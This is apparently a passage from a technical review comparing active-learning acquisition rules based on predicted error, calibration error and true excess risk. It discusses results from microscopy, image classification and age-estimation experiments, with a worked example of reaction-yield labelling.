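*Curiosity Driven Exploration to Optimize Structure-Property Learning in Microscopy* (Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues, 2025) uses predicted errors to choose where an atomic force microscope takes measurements. The microscope can image a whole film of lead titanate but can measure the material's response to a voltage at only a limited number of spots. Each measurement is a spectrum of 64 or more numbers. A neural network learns to predict the spectrum at a spot from the small patch of image around it, and the aim is to choose spots that make the network accurate. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would first have to reduce each spectrum to a single number, which discards most of the information, whereas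 the prediction error is a single number that takes the whole spectrum into account.

The version that they compared with random selection works as follows:

1. Compress every image patch into a few numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short code.
2. Measure spectra at 30 spots whose codes are spread out, and train the main network on them.
3. Train an error predictor to predict the main network's squared error from a patch's code. Divide the errors by their average first, so that they change less as the main network improves.
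4. Measure the spot with the highest score, retrain both networks and repeat.

The score after $n$ measurements is

$$A_j = (1-e^{-\lambda n})\,C_j + e^{-\lambda n}E_j,$$

where $C_j$ is the predicted error at spot $j$, $E_j$ is large if the spot's code is far from those of all measured spots, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the emphasis moves from distance to error.

Across 100 trials of 200 spectra each, run on existing data, this gave a lower error than random selection. Many of the chosen spots lay on domain walls, the boundaries between regions with different polarisation, where the spectrum is harder to predict. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from predicting errors and how much from spreading out the measurements. Spreading them out probably mattered, because Vatsavai and colleagues found that the search could get stuck if the first spots were unrepresentative.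 The error predictor then underestimated the error on unfamiliar patches, so the search never visited them.

They also ran the method live on the microscope with a more complex film, and the resulting network made reasonable predictions. They warn that the error could stay high at a spot containing only noise, however many spectra the microscope collects nearby. Their suggested remedies include human intervention and avoiding similar patches when the error stops falling.

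For classifiers, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, use calibration error as the signal. They take an unlabelled photograph and find labelled ones for which the classifier made similar predictions. If the classifier gives the new photograph an 80% probability of showing a cat, but only 60% of the similar cases were cats, the estimated error is 20 percentage points. Formally, the score is

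$$\left\lVert \frac{\sum_i k(h(x),h(x_i))\,y_i}{\sum_i k(h(x),h(x_i))} - h(x) \right\rVert_p^p,$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ written as a vector of zeros and a one, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two predictions are. The rule queries the photograph with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the least confident prediction.

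The score depends on the photograph only through the classifier's prediction, so two very different photographs with the same prediction get the same score. The classifier has also trained on the labels in the formula, so it may look better calibrated than it is. Bui and colleagues prove that the average calibration error over the unlabelled pool is at most $\varepsilon$ if the estimates are unbiased and training has brought the average error on the queried examples down to $\varepsilon$. These are strong assumptions for a network that can memorise its labels.

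The method still did well in tests. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, its final accuracy was 81.9%, against 80.8% for BALD and 77.9% for random selection, and it had the lowest calibration error. On CIFAR-10 it tied at 67.0% with BADGE, a method that combines uncertainty with diversity, and was again better calibrated. Querying by calibration error alone gave lower accuracy and worse calibration than the full rule. Uncertainty decided more of the choices in later rounds, although exact ties between real numbers should be rare. Presumably many scores had become too small to tell apart.

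### Current error and removable error

A label's usefulness depends on how much error it removes, which can be very different from the current error at the input it labels. Suppose a chemist wants accurate predictions for 52 reactions. Two are unlike any other reaction, and one of these has very noisy measurements while the other has precise ones. The remaining 50 belong to one family and have the same true yield, and the surrogate correctly treats their yields as equal.

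The surrogate's posterior variance is 16 squared percentage points for every reaction, but its actual errors are 12 percentage points for the noisy reaction, 10 for the isolated one and 5 for each member of the family. A new label closes a fraction $w = 16/(16+\sigma_n^2)$ of the gap between the prediction and the measured yield. If the current error is $d$, the expected squared error afterwards is $(1-w)^2d^2 + w^2\sigma_n^2$.

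| Reaction to label | Noise variance | Squared error now | Squared error after | Total removed | Total the surrogate expects to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 144 | 144 | 118 | 26 | 1.6 |
| Isolated | 4 | 100 | 6.6 | 93 | 12.8 |
| Any of the 50 in the family | 4 | 25 | 3.6 | 1,072 | 640 |

Ranking the three choices by current error puts them in exactly the wrong order. The noisy reaction comes first. These errors are excess risk, with the noise already subtracted, but noise still limits how much one measurement can improve the model. The family comes last, although labelling any member improves 50 predictions.

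The last column shows integrated variance reduction, which uses no information about the actual errors. It greatly underestimates how much each label would help, but it ranks the choices correctly because it accounts for the noise and for how many reactions each label affects.

Ranking reactions by their current error would be correct if the reactions were unrelated, equally noisy and equally important. With $w = 0.8$ and a noise variance of 4, a label would then reduce the squared error by $0.96d^2 - 2.56$ on average, which increases with the current error. If the prediction is already correct, a noisy label makes it worse on average.

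Misspecification can separate the two quantities further, as it did for the straight line fitted to a curve.

Paplhám and colleagues compared current and removable error in a one-dimensional problem where they could calculate both exactly. The model was correctly specified, so all of its errors came from having only 50 training points. The 20% of inputs with the highest excess risk and the 20% with the highest expected error reduction overlapped by at most about half.

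### Choosing labels by the true excess risk

Real datasets rarely allow this comparison, because one label per image does not reveal the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of their labels as the true probabilities. If 90% of annotators label an image "cat" and the model gives that label a probability of 55%, the excess risk under log loss is 0.29.

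They first tested whether methods that are good at finding errors are also good at choosing which images to label. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each one's epistemic estimate identified images with high excess risk, and again by how well it worked as an acquisition function. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18. Deep ensembles were eighth at identifying excess risk and first at active learning. Random variation is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since the excess-risk rankings had a correlation of 0.93 across training runs. However, each method trained its own kind of network, so its active learning result also depends on how accurate that network was.

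A more direct test selects images to label by their true excess risk, which requires repeated labels for the whole pool. Two sources provide these. One is DCIC, a collection of image datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species, of which seven real datasets were large enough. Paplhám and colleagues started with 500 labelled images and added the 500 with the highest excess risk in each of eight rounds (half as many on the Benthic dataset). Labelling an image revealed all of its annotators' votes in one version of the test and only the majority label in the other. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the rounds and three repeats.

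| Dataset | All votes, random | All votes, excess risk | Majority label, random | Majority label, excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 69.3% | 68.5% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| MiceBone | 80.9% | 80.8% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Pig | 56.8% | 55.2% | 51.0% | 47.7% |
| Plankton | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| Treeversity#1 | 81.1% | 81.2% | 77.2% | 74.1% |
| Treeversity#6 | 78.3% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 73.2% |
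| Turkey | 85.3% | 86.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |

With all votes, selecting by the true excess risk was about as good as random selection. With majority labels, it was worse than random selection in every repeat on six of the seven datasets. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, margin and the disagreement from Monte Carlo dropout, beat the true excess risk in 79 of 81 comparisons and random selection in 72.

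The disadvantage came mostly from the early rounds. After the last round, choosing images with high excess risk had produced more accurate networks than choosing at random on four of the seven datasets with all votes, and on five with majority labels. The rule therefore looks better for someone with a large budget who cares only about the final model, although three repeats are too few to be sure of small differences.

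The results were poor probably in part because the rule selected images using log loss, while the evaluation counted correct classifications. Suppose 60% of annotators call a photograph a cat and the network predicts a cat with 99% confidence. The excess risk is 1.18, but the predicted class is already right, and the majority label would only make the network more confident. If all annotators call another photograph a cat, but the network gives that class a probability of 45% and predicts a different one, the excess risk is only 0.80, even though a label could correct the prediction. Networks trained on majority labels tend to be too confident about ambiguous images, which may be why the rule did worse with those labels.

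The second source, APPA-REAL, contains photographs of faces, each with many people's guesses of the person's age. Here the selection and the evaluation both used absolute error. Paplhám and colleagues started with 100 labelled faces and added 100 in each of ten rounds, with five repeats. They trained a separate model for each of the fourteen methods, using features from the same fixed network.

When labels revealed all votes, selecting by the true excess risk beat random selection for all fourteen methods. But for ten of them, selecting by the method's own estimate of epistemic or total uncertainty did better than both. That count favours the methods' own estimates, because it uses the better of the two for each method. The epistemic estimate alone beat the true excess risk for nine methods and tied with it for one. The differences were often small. For the deep ensemble, the average error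 was 6.32 years with random selection, 6.12 with the true excess risk and 6.09 with its own epistemic estimate.

The result reversed when each face came with a single label, the median guess. The true excess risk then beat the epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen methods. The median is the best prediction under absolute error, so each label was exactly what the model should have predicted. That may be why large errors were easier to remove in this version.

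On APPA-REAL with all votes, selecting by the true aleatoric uncertainty was worse than random selection for every method. Subtracting this noise from the total expected loss, which Vasilyev and colleagues estimate, gives the excess risk. Selecting by excess risk was better than selecting by total expected loss for thirteen of the fourteen methods, but usually by less than a tenth of a year.

### How far the result reaches

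These experiments are strong evidence that better error estimates do not automatically lead to better queries, but error predictors may still be useful for choosing queries. An error predictor averages over inputs with similar features, so it tends to favour regions where many predictions are bad. The exact excess risk also picks out isolated mistakes, which may be outliers whose labels do little to improve other predictions. Choosing queries by an imperfect estimate could therefore work better than choosing them by the exact value.

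The "true" excess risk is also only as accurate as the annotators' votes. If five people label an image and all say "cat", the share of all people who would say so could easily be 80%. The selection therefore depends partly on who happened to label each image.

Choosing hundreds of images at once may have worsened the results, because the images with the highest excess risk may have been redundant, like the most uncertain fluorine compounds in the materials experiments. The ordinary scores did better with the same batch sizes, but their top choices may have been more varied. Choosing one image at a time would test whether batching contributed.

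Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, seem to find the opposite. They derived measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from four loss functions and used each measure as an acquisition function. Measures of excess risk performed best as a group. The top one had an average rank of 12.6 across datasets and repeats, compared with 20.5 for random selection (lower is better).

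However, these are a deep ensemble's estimates of its own excess risk, calculated by comparing the members' predictions with one another or with their average. Under squared error, the basic version is twice the variance of the members' predictions, so it misses errors that all the members share, which the excess risk measured by Paplhám and colleagues includes. The two studies are compatible, since both found that a model's own uncertainty can be used to choose useful labels.

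Fishkov and colleagues' results also depend on the choice of measure. Under squared error, the ensemble's variance had an average rank of 17.5 and a measure of noise alone had 16.5, a difference well within the variation between repeats. The best measure came from a different loss function. They tried more than fifty measures, so part of its lead may be luck.

Predicted errors could still be useful inside a global rule, because expected error reduction adds up changes in excess risk over all the inputs of interest. In the example of the 52 reactions, an error predictor could estimate the squared error in the large family at about 25, while the surrogate's variance is 16. The chemist would still need the surrogate's covariances to know that one label affects the predictions for all 50 reactions. A rule that combined predicted errors with covariances could correct the size of the expected improvement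 and still identify where it occurs. It would also need to predict the error after retraining, which is harder to learn because a label's effect can be observed only after that label is acquired.

None of the experiments with the true excess risk involved a search for an optimum, where an error matters only if it could change which candidate looks best. If the best yield so far is 81%, it makes no difference whether a reaction predicted to yield 20% really yields 5% or 35%. But if the prediction is 75%, the same 15-point error could make the search miss a yield of 90%. DEUP accounts for this in optimisation because expected improvement also uses the predicted yield. Paplhám and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against querying wherever the error is largest, but they provide little evidence about using predicted errors to correct the standard deviations in a search.
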